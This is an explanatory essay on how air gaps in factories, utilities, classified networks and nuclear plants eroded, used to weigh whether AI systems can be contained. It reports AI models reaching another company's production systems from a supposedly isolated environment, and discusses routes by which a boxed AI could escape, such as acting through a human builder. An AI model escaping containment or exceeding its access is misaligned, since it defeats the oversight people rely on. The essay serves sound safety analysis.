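# Erosion of air gaps in industrial and classified computing as a precedent for AI containment

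## What an air gap is, and what its history is said to show about AI

An air gap is the physical separation of a computer or network from all outside networks, with no cable or radio link between them. Governments use air gaps to guard classified information, and operators of power stations, factories and water systems have used them to protect machinery from outsiders. Over about thirty years, many of these owners connected their isolated systems to outside networks for convenience and efficiency, and attackers learned to reach some systems that had no such connection. Writers on AI safety now cite this history when they ask whether developers could confine a dangerous AI system to its own computers.

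The usual technical definition of an air gap, given in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), requires that the two sides have no physical connection and that data pass between them "only manually, under human control". The glossary's example is a person carrying a disk from one computer to another across a room. Data may therefore routinely cross an air gap by hand.

Isolation is the general word for anything meant to stop data crossing a boundary, and it also covers much looser arrangements than an air gap. A firewall sits on a working link and passes or drops traffic according to rules, so a mistake in the rules can open the boundary without anyone touching a cable. A sandbox is a computing environment in which a program, or an AI model, can run without reaching other systems. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology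 (NIST) adds that a program in one usually has no access to the file system or the network. This barrier is mostly software, and software has flaws. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI models reached another company's production systems in July 2026, they started from an environment that OpenAI believed to be isolated. That environment had no air gap, because a network route led out of it.

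### Three things isolation can protect

Isolation can keep secrets from leaving, keep outside commands away from machinery, or keep the outside world safe from whatever runs inside. The direction of the danger depends on the purpose, and it affects what the owner has to give up. A data diode, a piece of hardware that lets data flow only one way, is a good test of this.

| What isolation protects | What must not cross | Who relies on it | What a data diode leaves the owner |
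|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Information going out | Military and intelligence networks | Fresh data can come in |
| Machinery | Commands coming in | Power, water and manufacturing plants | Readings can go out to the office |
| The outside world | Harmful code or actions going out | Malware laboratories, AI test environments | Data can come in, but nobody outside receives the results |

Intelligence agencies and plant operators can block data flow in the dangerous direction and still get much of what they want from flow in the other. But people who run an AI system want its output, which flows in the dangerous direction.

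An industrial control system is the set of computers and controllers that runs a physical process such as power generation, water treatment or manufacturing. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems are industrial control systems that supervise distant sites, such as the pumps along a pipeline, from one control room. According to NIST's 2023 guide to securing industrial control systems, operators typically put safety first and rank correct, continuous operation ahead of secrecy. Early systems stood alone and used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols. Later ones adopted ordinary operating systems and network protocols so that business offices could read their data and engineers could log in from elsewhere, which left them far less isolated. These systems can also be fragile. On one live SCADA network, a routine query to identify the machines present made a nine-foot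 robotic arm swing through 180 degrees. A natural gas utility hired consultants to test the security of its enterprise network, the ordinary office network that normally connects to the internet. The consultants strayed into a part directly connected to the SCADA system and locked that system up, leaving the utility unable to send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

Secrecy is the first priority on classified networks, but even the agencies that run them maintain official ways to move data between them. A government holds material of different sensitivity on separate networks, and moving a file to a less secret network may require formally downgrading its classification. Agencies also have to share material with allies and with each other. People carry some of it by hand on USB drives, discs and laptops, and some passes through approved devices that filter data between networks of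 different classification. NIST's glossary lists such a device under *cross domain solution* and allows for both manual and automatic transfer. The NSA's National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office oversees these links across the US government.

AI containment belongs mainly to the third purpose. It means keeping an AI system from affecting anything outside a chosen boundary. Older writing calls this boxing, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), which concerns artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), defines the task as preventing the system from tampering with its environment "without authorization". It also requires that testers' observations of the system stay trustworthy, which an air gap does not help with. AI developers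 also have an ordinary secret to protect, the model weights. A trained model consists of this large file of numbers, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. A single sealed computer room might both contain the system and protect the weights, but success at one would be weak evidence of success at the other.

### The argument from precedent

Most of the historical cases concern secrets and machinery. The argument that carries them over to AI runs roughly as follows.

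1. Isolation costs its users something every working day.
2. The harm it prevents is rare, and nobody knows how likely it is.
3. Users therefore add conduits, which are routes by which data crosses the boundary: a cable, a radio link, a shared service, a carried drive.
4. A system with no network link still takes in updates, files and people, and each of these is a conduit too.

If the premises hold for AI, developers who isolate a system will tend to connect it eventually, and something may cross the boundary even if the system stays disconnected.

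The daily burden of running an air gap is well documented. In a 2017 post addressed to governments, Microsoft listed a second set of servers, routers and management tools, capacity for peaks that seldom occur, maintenance that nobody can do remotely, and staff time lost moving information between devices. Isolated machines also miss security patches. Microsoft sells cloud services and so had an incentive to emphasize these problems, but users report the same thing. *The Risk of Air Gaps* (2009), a first-hand account of an office with separated networks, describes an internal wiki that was set up to help colleagues work together but that about half of them couldn't use because of the gap.

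Costs like these can lead a sensible owner to give up an air gap. Suppose a connection saves the owner an amount *s* each year, and a successful attack through it, with yearly probability *p*, would cost the owner *L*. The owner comes out ahead by connecting whenever *s* is greater than *p* × *L*. The owner can see *s* in a budget but has to guess *p*, and *L* counts only the owner's own losses. Private companies own much of the critical infrastructure in the United States, and NIST warns that a failure in one system can cascade into others, so part of the damage would fall on people with no say in the decision. Owners can therefore connect too much without being careless. The inequality also implies that isolation should last where *L* is enormous and the owner bears it, or where a regulator takes the choice away.

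Individual employees make the same trade on a smaller scale. The 2009 account raises the concern that inconvenience was driving some staff to swap network cables on their machines, and warns that a visitors' wireless service would let employees plug in USB wireless cards and join it from computers on the protected side. Microsoft mentions staff who fall back on private email. These reports describe the temptation but don't count how many people gave in. The drawbacks of isolation may also be only part of the reason equipment was connected. Sloan (2026), in *The Galactica option*, thinks many things went online in the early 2000s simply because they could. If so, owners could unplug a good deal of equipment today and lose little.

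*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) states the fourth premise mathematically. It models computers as points joined by links that appear and vanish on a schedule that repeats every *T* steps. Of the links between inside and outside, *A* are always live and *R* are live at just one step in each cycle. An inspector who arrives at a random moment will usually see *A* crossing links, but permanent separation requires blocking all *A* + *R*. An air gap is the case where *A* is zero. If staff carry a drive across on one day in thirty, an inspector who picks a day at random has a 29 in 30 chance of finding a perfect gap. Watching for *w* consecutive steps catches the crossing with probability *w*/*T*, and an intruder who can choose when to cross after the watch has ended will always get past a watch shorter than the whole cycle.

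By the same arithmetic, a defender who knows exactly when transfers happen can concentrate on those moments and hold, on average, only *R*/*T* blocks in place. Takashita interprets the inspection of removable media this way. An inspected link counts as blocked in the model, but a real scanner has to recognise what is wrong with the file.

### Erosion and breach

The premises support two claims that people often confuse. Premises 1 to 3 predict erosion, in which the people who own and run an isolated system gradually add links to it. Premise 4 explains how a breach, in which something crosses an isolation boundary that the owners did not intend to let through, can happen with no network link present. The gas utility suffered both, since someone had connected the SCADA system to the office network long before the consultants crossed over by mistake.

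Evidence for erosion comes from counting how many of the plants that began isolated had connected twenty years later, and from finding out what kept the others isolated. Evidence for breach comes from case histories. A single good one proves that an air gap can be crossed, but it is very little help in estimating how often to expect this, because an air gap that works produces no incident report. In the AI case, erosion does not require a capable AI system, since the developer does the connecting. The likelihood of breach depends heavily on the skill of an intruder or, for containment, on the abilities of the system inside.

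The history is arguably less damning than it sounds. Connecting plants to networks let companies monitor them in real time, repair them remotely and share data that had been confined to the control room. Much of the harm was limited, since four hours without gas is a problem for a utility but far from a catastrophe. Some systems also stayed isolated. *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), written by an employee of a company that sells one-way gateways, reports that true air gaps survived in the most sensitive control systems and argues that one-way hardware preserves their most important benefits in other systems. Microsoft, which has the opposite commercial interest, accepts separation for classified military networks and nuclear plants. Agreement between two vendors with rival products is fairly good evidence that isolation is worthwhile in such systems. Sloan goes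 further and says an air gap improves baseline security about a thousandfold, though this figure is better read as emphasis than as a measurement.

### What people writing about AI make of it

*Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises the pessimists' case. It says that an AI on computers buried under a dozen metres of concrete would be "safe, but useless". It argues that developers want systems that change the world, that connected systems earn more, and that a company that held back would lose out to a more reckless one. This is the strongest form of the claim that isolation erodes. The page then supposes that one company does hold back, and lets its AI talk to a single person, Alice, who is to build the technologies it invents. Alice will have to do many things she does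 not fully understand, so the AI can act through her without ever persuading her to let it out.

In air-gap terms, a harmful design hidden in the AI's answers would be a breach through a conduit that the owners opened on purpose, and cutting network connections would not close it. How widely the argument applies depends on what Alice can check. She can use a separate program to verify a mathematical proof, so she has to take little on trust, but she would have to trust much more of a blueprint for an unfamiliar machine.

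In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the research organisation RAND take the other side. They concede that perfect containment may never exist, but hypothesise that safeguards built on physical and mathematical limits could delay even a superintelligent AI, force it to use more resources and make it easier to detect. They say this hypothesis still needs testing. They also argue that even an AI can't be sure of persuading humans, and that requiring several people to approve an action makes persuasion harder.

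*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that air gapping was "already broken by Stuxnet", the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection. This objection fails because one breach refutes only the claim that air gaps are impassable, which the RAND pair never made. The reply more usefully distinguishes containing an AI at its source from stopping it where it tries to do harm. RAND's proposal is about the latter, protecting infrastructure from an AI that is already outside. The industrial record is direct evidence about that kind of protection, but only indirect evidence about containing an AI at its source.

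### When a precedent supports a prediction

A past case is a guide to a new one only to the extent that the same causes are present. The causes of air-gap erosion are mostly about people: who decides to make a connection, what they save by making it, who bears the consequences if it goes wrong, and whether anyone can overrule the decision. Time also matters, because a control system may run for decades, and a small yearly chance that somebody adds a link becomes large over that period. If the chance were 5 per cent a year, to take an invented figure, the chance of at least one new link over twenty years would be about 64 per cent. A six-week test of an AI model leaves much less time for this to happen, so a new link is less likely unless the pressure to connect is far stronger.

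A breach of an air gap is a precedent for AI containment only if the two cases match physically and technically, with the same kind of conduit, an intruder of comparable ability, and a crossing in the same direction. Malware that reached an air-gapped plant from outside shows that something could get in, but not that something already inside could have got out without outside help.

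## How factories and utilities connected their control systems

Factories and utilities lost their isolation mostly through small additions. From the 1990s on, owners linked their control systems to other networks for half a dozen reasons. Each link made sense to whoever asked for it, and nobody had to decide that outsiders should be able to reach the whole plant.

### Reasons to connect, and the conduits they left

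Plant devices once communicated through proprietary analogue controls over twisted-pair wire. Microcontrollers arrived in the 1970s and let operators supervise hundreds of components from a distance, but each industry and manufacturer devised its own protocols. Customers wanted cheaper equipment that worked across brands, and standards bodies spent nearly two decades developing a common standard. The international standard of 1999 contained eight sets of protocols in almost 4,000 pages. A shorter version four years later settled on Ethernet, the technology used in office networks.

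*An Internet-Wide View of ICS Devices* (Mirian, Ma et al., 2016) points out that the common control protocols were designed for closed networks and have no built-in security. Manufacturers layered them on Ethernet and TCP/IP, the basic protocols of the internet, without making them more secure. Anyone who can reach a controller that uses Modbus, a typical protocol from 1979, can often take complete control of it. Ordinary PCs became common as operators' screens around the time of Windows 95, according to a message that Jimmy Hess (2011) answered on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators. Many of those PCs were still running in 2011 and had since joined a network. The new equipment was cheaper and interchangeable, and although it did not itself connect the plant to the office, owners could now do so with little more than a cable.

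Managers wanted plant and business networks connected so they could get production data. Owners linked the historian, the database that records a plant's readings over time, to the enterprise network so that planners could see from their desks how much the plant was making and engineers could see where it lost output. Businesses still wanted this data when the link was forbidden. In a comment under *SCADA Security*, a blog post by the controls engineer Eric Byres, one reader describes joining a project that had ruled out any connection between the plant and business networks without considering how the business would get its plant information. The reader's solution was a data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction.

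Suppliers wanted to diagnose faults without sending someone to the site, which saved them travel costs and got the owner's plant running again sooner. The modems and remote-login services they used became routes into the control systems, and were often badly protected. *Thousands Of Industrial Control Systems At Risk* (Hoover, 2013) reports that the US government's response team for control systems warned in 2011 that remote access "all too often" ran straight over the internet with no firewall and with default passwords that anyone could look up. Protection can also lapse after it has been set up. Infracritical's *Project SHINE (SHodan INtelligence Extraction) Findings Report* (2014) gives the example of a company that protects a link between two sites with a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel across the internet. When the link fails, a technician removes the tunnel to see whether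 it is the cause, gets the link working, and doesn't always put the tunnel back.

Using ordinary PCs also meant keeping ordinary software up to date. Byres, writing in Communications of the ACM, lists files that a plant takes in, including corrected control logic from a consultant, an update for the PDF reader that staff use to view manuals, a better recipe from the laboratory, and antivirus signatures. These files improved reliability and security, and they arrived over a network link or on removable media. Many plants missed some of the security benefit, and an owner could open these routes into a plant yet leave its systems unpatched. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, found internet-facing controllers with critical flaws that had gone unpatched for years after disclosure, and suspect that owners avoid patches because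 installing them means downtime.

Pump houses, substations and remote wells have no staff on site, so a remote connection saves the operator a drive for every reading and adjustment. A mobile modem is often the only practical link. Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports in its *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) that about 70 per cent of exposed control-system hosts are on consumer and mobile networks. Registration records for addresses on these networks usually name the phone company, so a researcher who finds an exposed controller may have no way to warn its operator. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that attackers were changing the passwords and network addresses of exposed controllers at water utilities, causing boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. It added that operators, vendors or contractors may have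 installed undocumented modems.

Electricity trading gave power companies another reason to connect their control systems. Once countries opened wholesale markets, generators had to follow schedules set outside the plant, and grid operators had to exchange current data with neighbouring companies. The connections gave traders a larger market and grid operators a fuller view of power flows. They run between the control centres of different companies, so neither company controls both ends. ICCP, a common protocol for these connections, carries real-time commands as well as records, and Mirian and colleagues note that it sends them all in clear text.

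### The Purdue model and the links that cut through it

Engineers usually describe a plant network with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels by how close it is to the physical process. The table follows Rodda and Mavroudis's account of the model and adds the conduits just described.

| Level | What sits there | Typical conduit from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Office computers and business systems | Ordinary internet connection |
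| 3 | Historians, scheduling, engineers' workstations | Office link to the historian; drives and laptops carrying updates |
| 2 | Operators' screens, SCADA servers | Remote login for suppliers and staff |
| 1 | Controllers that run the equipment | Mobile modem at an unstaffed site |
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | None of its own; it follows Level 1 |

The arrangement protects a plant only if traffic moves one level at a time, with a barrier at each step. An intruder then has to get through the office network and Levels 3 and 2 before reaching a controller. A well-configured historian link removes little of this protection because it ends at Level 3, while a modem on a controller removes nearly all of it because an intruder can dial in directly and bypass the other levels.

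Another reader of Byres's blog realized while writing a comment that a plant he had thought was isolated had one of these shortcuts. Its two operator PCs ran Windows NT and were not connected to any outside network. Their USB ports didn't work because Windows NT had no drivers for them, and staff wrote backups only onto new blank CDs. But a serial cable ran from the controllers to the site's records system, and the owner had routed it through a device on the corporate network for convenience. This left the Level 1 controllers with no air gap, even though they matter more than the Level 2 PCs, which had something close to one.

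Newer equipment makes such shortcuts easier. Many controllers now come with their own web server and remote-login service, and some can send data directly to a cloud platform, according to *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, a study by the security-ratings company Bitsight (Umbelino, 2026). A buyer can connect Level 1 to the internet by switching on a feature. Controllers are poorly suited to a direct connection because their makers designed them for precise timing and decades of service in harsh conditions, and owners can't simply replace them with better-protected office hardware.

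### What inspectors found inside plants

In May 2011 Sean McGurk, then director of the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre, gave the most widely quoted evidence on these internal links at the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's hearing *Cybersecurity* (2011). He said the department had conducted hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies and "in no case" had it found the control network separate from the enterprise network. The two networks had 11 direct connections on average, and up to 250 in extreme cases.

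McGurk returned to the subject some years later, when he was working for a security company. FedScoop's *Industrial control systems at high risk* quotes him as saying that he had conducted over 500 assessments around the world, and that the owners had wrongly assured him each time that there were no such connections. One of the links was a printer that the office and the plant shared to save time and money. If this account is right, the people responsible for the plants had missed much of the erosion.

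These numbers may be unreliable. McGurk gave them in speech, with no published data behind them, and never defined a direct connection, so the term might cover both an unprotected cable and a link through a strict firewall. He also gave the same average of 11 in the later talk, which could mean that it was stable or that he was repeating an old figure.

A bigger problem is that the plants were not chosen at random. McGurk told the committee that assessments were "completely voluntary", that his teams had done 75 in the past year, and that they also went out when a company reported an intrusion. An owner who really had cut every link had less reason to invite a team in. If a random sample of 300 plants had included no isolated ones, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all plants were isolated, but this sample does not support that conclusion. I read the testimony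 as strong evidence that connection was normal among companies that sought help, and that owners' assurances were unreliable. It is much weaker evidence of how many isolated plants remained.

If, for illustration, each conduit independently had a 2 per cent chance of compromise in any year, the chance of at least one compromise among *n* conduits would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 20 per cent a year for 11 conduits and about 99 per cent for 250.

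Independence is a strong assumption. If all 11 conduits run through the same model of firewall, or accept the same supplier's password, a single flaw opens all of them. In the extreme case where they always fail together, the yearly risk stays at 2 per cent however many conduits there are. Umbelino also expects a contractor's mistake at one facility to recur at the others that the contractor set up. Such a flaw can make it more likely that many plants fail in the same week, even if each plant's own risk is fairly low. It is also unrealistic to give every conduit the same 2 per cent risk. One forgotten modem, which an attacker will look for, adds more risk at a 15 per cent chance of compromise than seven ordinary links.

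### What scans found from outside

Other researchers have counted the control equipment that anyone can reach over the public internet. Their totals range from 179 devices to nearly 20 million.

Infracritical's Project SHINE produced one of the best-known figures for internet-connected control systems. Between April 2012 and January 2014, its team ran 927 search terms through Shodan, a search engine that records how internet-connected devices respond, and collected 2,186,971 hits. The terms covered not only controllers but also supporting equipment such as backup power supplies and network switches. The team did not remove duplicates, so a device could be counted more than once if it matched several terms or reappeared under a new address. Infracritical calls the result a "gross first order estimate". The project's report also gives separate Shodan counts for five control-system protocols,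 which total only about 36,000. The team concluded from spot checks that most of the exposures were accidental.

By January 2013, the project's researchers, with help from Homeland Security, had cut about 500,000 suspect addresses to about 7,200 in the United States that were "directly related to control systems", Hoover reports. Dropping foreign addresses may account for some of the reduction. Many of the remaining devices had weak or default passwords, or no password at all.

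Mirian and colleagues, at the universities of Illinois and Michigan, used a stricter test. Between December 2015 and March 2016, they scanned the entire address space of IPv4, the older internet addressing system. They sent each candidate a harmless query in its own protocol and counted only those that gave a suitable reply. For Modbus, 3.5 million hosts had the right port open, but only about 23,000 answered the query, fewer than one in a hundred. Across five protocols, they found more than 65,000 systems, over half of them for building automation such as heating and lighting.

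The newest counts disagree just as much. At the high end, Palo Alto Networks' *The Cartography of Risk* (2026) reports nearly 20 million "operational technology-related" devices in 2024, up from 6 million a year earlier. Operational technology is the industry's name for control systems and related equipment. The company gives the increase as 332 per cent, but a rise from 6 to 20 million is about 233 per cent. It also sells a product for finding exposed devices. At the low end, Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* started with 311 Modbus responses and kept 179 after strict filtering.

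| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infracritical | 2012–14 | Search-term hits, with duplicates | 2,186,971 |
| Hoover | January 2013 | US addresses judged to be control systems | About 7,200 |
| Mirian and colleagues | 2015–16 | Devices answering in one of five protocols | Over 65,000 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 2024 | Devices "related" to operational technology | Nearly 20 million |
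| Rodda and Mavroudis | 2025 | Shodan results for 15 protocols | 68,243 |
| Umbelino | 2025 | Unique addresses per month, 15 protocols | About 180,000 |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Distinct hosts with control services or tools | About 134,000 |
| Comparitech | 2026 | Modbus devices after strict filtering | 179 |

Much of the variation in these counts comes from how each team defines a control system. Censys' *Research Report* (2024) found about 40,000 exposed devices in the United States, but only about 18,000 excluding building controls. The totals also depend on the unit counted. One host can run several services, and a device on a mobile network may use several addresses in a month, so Umbelino's monthly figure can exceed the number of devices online at any moment. Security researchers further inflate the totals by setting up fake controllers to attract attackers, and Rodda and Mavroudis warn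 that Shodan recognises only the familiar kinds of these decoys.

Comparing one company's figures over time is more reliable than comparing figures from different companies. Bitsight's *The Unforgivable Exposure of ICS/OT* reported a 12 per cent rise in 2024 and a trend towards 200,000 addresses in 2025, but the count for the same 13 protocols peaked in January 2025 and then stayed around 170,000. Censys saw growth of about 4 per cent between 2024 and early 2026. Exposure seems to have roughly levelled off, though it remains high.

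*Uncovering Vulnerable Industrial Control Systems from the Internet Core*, a 2019 study, examined control-system traffic passing through an internet provider and an internet exchange, where networks hand data to one another. The researchers discarded traffic from addresses that had also contacted their decoys, since it probably came from people scanning for control systems. At the exchange 96 per cent of the traffic remained, so some industrial operators were running control traffic across the public internet. At the provider only 1.5 per cent remained, so nearly all the apparent control traffic there came from scanners.

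None of these figures gives the rate at which air gaps eroded, because nobody knows the total number of control systems. Many of the exposed devices were probably never isolated. About 16 per cent of the Modbus devices that Mirian and colleagues could identify monitored solar panels, and owners may well have put these devices online the day they installed them. The scans also miss most of the connections McGurk described. A plant with 250 links to its office network, all behind a company firewall, would add nothing to any total in the table.

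### Is the air gap a myth?

Byres quotes McGurk's testimony in Communications of the ACM and draws the most sweeping conclusion from it. He argues that, with few exceptions, true air gaps do not exist in industrial control, and that believing in them is dangerous. Modern plants need a steady supply of files from outside. Without a network link, engineers will bring them in on a USB drive, a laptop or a CD, or will install a modem. Byres says these routes are harder to manage than a network link and "just as easy to infect". Meanwhile, an owner who thinks the plant is isolated neglects other defences. He adds that Siemens recommended an air gap in a 2011 security advisory but withdrew the advice within months, and that the major suppliers' engineering guides never mention one.

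In *SCADA Air Gaps*, Byres objects to the belief that a control system can be completely isolated, because an owner who believes this relies on a single defence. He says he has no objection to data diodes or any other technology.

Byres had a commercial interest in this argument, since his company, Tofino Security, sold industrial firewalls. The suppliers he cites sell networked equipment, so their manuals are unlikely to advise against networks. He could still be right, but his main independent evidence is McGurk's voluntary assessments, which can't show that no isolated plants exist.

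Part of the dispute is over what counts as an air gap. People can carry data across an air gap by hand, so a plant that uses USB drives may still have one, but a plant that installs a modem does not, because a modem is a network link. The rest of the dispute is over the factual claim that carried media are as dangerous as the cables they replace. Byres supports this claim with examples, chiefly Stuxnet, which spread on USB drives, but gives no rates. On the invented figures used earlier, cutting 11 links removes a yearly risk of about 20 per cent, so the plant would be worse off only if the carried drives added a risk of more than 20 per cent. That might be true of a plant where anyone can plug in anything, but it is much less likely where staff use a few dedicated drives and scan them.

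Byres's exceptions also weaken his case. He says that his home thermostat probably has a true air gap, and that he is "led to believe" reactor control systems in nuclear plants do too. Reactors also need maintenance and software fixes, so if their operators can manage without a network link, isolation is possible for a complex plant. The question for everyone else is whether it is worthwhile.

Defenders of strict separation were becoming rare by then. Byres searched for security bloggers who favoured air gaps and found none. He quoted Paul Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro, who had written in 2008 that critical control systems should never connect to internet systems in any way. Ferguson replied that four years of talking to suppliers and operators had changed his mind, and that physical separation was not feasible.

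Hess defended the air gap on the NANOG list in November 2011. He argued that ordinary office security fails often, which may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a leaked file or having to restore a backup, but not when people could die because a city has lost its water supply. He would keep the control equipment for such services off any network containing a PC that had ever been on the internet. He also rejected the argument based on patching, because a patch fixes only the flaws that someone has found and may introduce new ones.

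The Windows NT plant partly supports Hess. Its only change in several years was to adjust the range of one instrument, so it hardly needed the steady supply of files that Byres describes. It lost its air gap because office staff wanted readings, which a data diode could have provided. Byres's point about belief is stronger, because the owner's sensible precautions with the PCs did nothing about the cable that everyone had overlooked.

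### Official advice on connecting plants and adding AI

Governments now mostly advise owners on how to connect safely. In January 2026 the British cybersecurity agency NCSC-UK and partners in six other countries published eight principles for connecting operational technology. They include standardising network connections, hardening the boundary, limiting the damage from a compromise, and logging and monitoring all connections. New Zealand's NCSC-NZ describes the principles as goals, not minimum requirements. According to WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology* (2026), the guidance responds to growing business and regulatory pressure to connect.

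The last of the eight principles is to establish an isolation plan, so that an owner can disconnect the plant in an emergency. This is much less demanding than a permanent air gap, but the plant must still be able to run without its links. An owner who has come to depend on remote staff or outside software may find that the plant can't run disconnected for long.

American and Australian agencies, again with partners, had issued separate principles on AI in operational technology in December 2025. The agencies ask owners to understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether they have a good enough reason to use it, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and fail-safes in place. HSToday's *CISA and International Partners Highlight Nation-State Cyber Risks in Industrial Networks* (2026) lists real-time analytics and predictive maintenance among the benefits of connection. These are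 also common uses of AI, so AI is likely to strengthen the motive to connect. How much isolation a plant loses depends on what the AI does. A model that predicts when a pump will fail needs only readings, which can leave the plant through a data diode. A model that adjusts the pump has to send commands, and if it runs on a supplier's computers, the owner must keep a conduit open into the control system for as long as the model controls the pump.

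## Nuclear power plants: an overlooked line in 2003 and a return to isolation

Industrial machinery has gradually been connected to outside networks, and nuclear plants are the main exception. When a computer worm entered an Ohio plant in 2003, US regulations already required reactor safety systems to stay isolated or only send data out. The plant's monitoring computers had much weaker protection, and over the following years the regulator made owners separate such systems from their office networks.

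### The worm at Davis-Besse

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone opening a file. The Slammer worm spread in January 2003 by exploiting a flaw in SQL Server 2000, a Microsoft database program. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier. Each infected machine sent 376-byte packets to random addresses, and a single packet could infect a vulnerable machine.

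FirstEnergy, which operated the Davis-Besse plant, had a firewall between its corporate network and the outside world that blocked the port (a numbered channel for network traffic) Slammer used. *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), a notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, gives the official account of how the worm bypassed this firewall. A consultant who supplied software to FirstEnergy had a T1 line, a dedicated data line, connected to the corporate network behind the firewall. Slammer infected a server at the consultant's company and entered the corporate network through this line on 25 January. It then spread to the plant's own network. FirstEnergy installed a firewall between the corporate and plant networks only afterwards.

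The worm's traffic slowed the plant's computers in the morning and eventually stopped them from communicating. At 4:50 p.m. operators lost the Safety Parameter Display System, a panel that shows the plant's most critical readings, for 4 hours and 50 minutes. At 5:13 p.m. they also lost the plant process computer, which helps them monitor the plant, for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Both systems were down for almost four and a half hours. Slammer existed only in a machine's working memory, so staff removed it by shutting down the infected server. They then patched the server and reconnected it.

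The NRC did not consider the event significant, because the worm never affected the systems that control and protect the reactor. *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003) reports that an analogue backup to the display panel also kept working. The reactor had been out of service since early 2002, when workers found a six-by-five-inch hole in its head, and it contained no fuel when the worm arrived.

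Edward Markey (2003), a member of Congress, found this unconvincing. He wrote to the NRC's chairman that future worms "will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants". He suggested that regulators had introduced the display panel because monitoring equipment failed in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and asked how it could then be irrelevant to safety. He also asked whether staff could have shut down the server safely while the reactor was running. Both sides have a point. Losing the panel could not have caused an accident, and the analogue backup would also have been available with the reactor running. But a worm can arrive at any time, including when something else has already gone wrong and operators most need clear readings.

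FirstEnergy had been relying on a firewall that the line bypassed. The firewall's rules were correct, so an audit of them would have found nothing wrong. In a February 2002 security order, the NRC had warned operators about outside connections that bypass protective measures. FirstEnergy's information technology staff handled the order but did not tell the plant's computer engineers what they were doing. If those engineers were responsible for the line, as Poulsen describes, the warning did not reach the people who knew about it. The engineers did not know about Microsoft's patch either.

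The plant network had no air gap, so this was a failure of a firewall boundary. Anyone who traced the cables could have found the T1 line. Afterwards, FirstEnergy required its staff to document every external connection, filter data entering the plant network as strictly as data entering the corporate one, and review new patches.

Other plants had similar weaknesses. Markey's letter quotes the NRC as saying that pilot studies at four of the country's 104 plants had identified "common vulnerabilities relating to the network architecture". The NRC had also told him that FirstEnergy broke none of its requirements, and he concluded that the requirements might be inadequate.

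### What the NRC required

The NRC at first relied on confidential security orders and a voluntary programme written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. In March 2009 it issued a general rule, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (section 73.54 of the federal regulations on nuclear energy). Each operator had to submit a cyber security plan and a timetable for carrying it out to the NRC for approval by 23 November 2009. The rule covers digital systems involved in safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. In 2010 the commissioners extended it to equipment outside the reactor that affects radiological safety.

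Two of the rule's provisions address what went wrong at Davis-Besse. Operators must train contractors as well as their own staff, and must evaluate any modification to a protected system before making it. The second provision helps prevent erosion of the air gap, because someone has to justify a new link before it exists. It might still have missed the consultant's line, which ran to the corporate network rather than to a protected system. Operators therefore also need a strong boundary between the corporate and plant networks, to protect the plant from unnoticed connections to the corporate network.

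The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, first issued in January 2010, describes one way to build this boundary. It ranks systems in five levels, according to Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. The most important systems are at Level 4, the innermost, so the numbering runs the opposite way from the Purdue model's. In the guide's model arrangement, data flow only outwards, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. Operators may use other methods if they can justify them to the NRC.

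The guide also gave operators a practical reason to prefer isolation. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft of the guide's first revision, lists many security controls for each important device. An operator can omit a control by documenting that the attack it guards against has no route to the device. According to the draft, digital isolation, meaning no digital pathway between a device and any other, meets many of the rule's requirements. Connecting equipment saves money in most industries, but at a nuclear plant a connection required extra paperwork for as long as it existed, so it was sometimes cheaper to leave the device unconnected.

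The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023) announced the final revision in February 2023. The revision clarified the guidance on layered defences and took account of real attacks, newer technology and problems found in inspections. The draft gave operators more freedom to base a device's controls on the harm that compromising it could cause.

### How a data diode works, and what gets past it

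One-way links between levels usually depend on data diodes. In a common design, an optical fibre runs from a light source on the plant side to a light sensor on the office side. The fibre has no light source at the office end and no sensor at the plant end, so the office cannot send data back through it. To reverse the flow, someone has to go to the site and swap the hardware.

Much ordinary network software does not work over such a link because it needs the receiver to confirm what has arrived. Engineers therefore put a computer on each side. The computer in the plant collects readings from the historian, supplies the confirmations it requires, and sends the readings down the fibre. The computer on the office side builds a copy of the database for planners to query. The sender receives no notice when a packet is lost, so it may send each one more than once. If one packet in a thousand were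 lost at random, sending every packet twice would reduce the loss to one in a million.

Slammer shows why the direction of the diode matters. A single packet could infect a machine without needing a reply, so the worm could have crossed a bare one-way link that pointed into the plant. A diode pointing outwards would have stopped it at the corporate network, and Davis-Besse's displays would have kept working even with the consultant's line in place.

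An outward diode blocks only what tries to come back through it, and a plant has other ways in.

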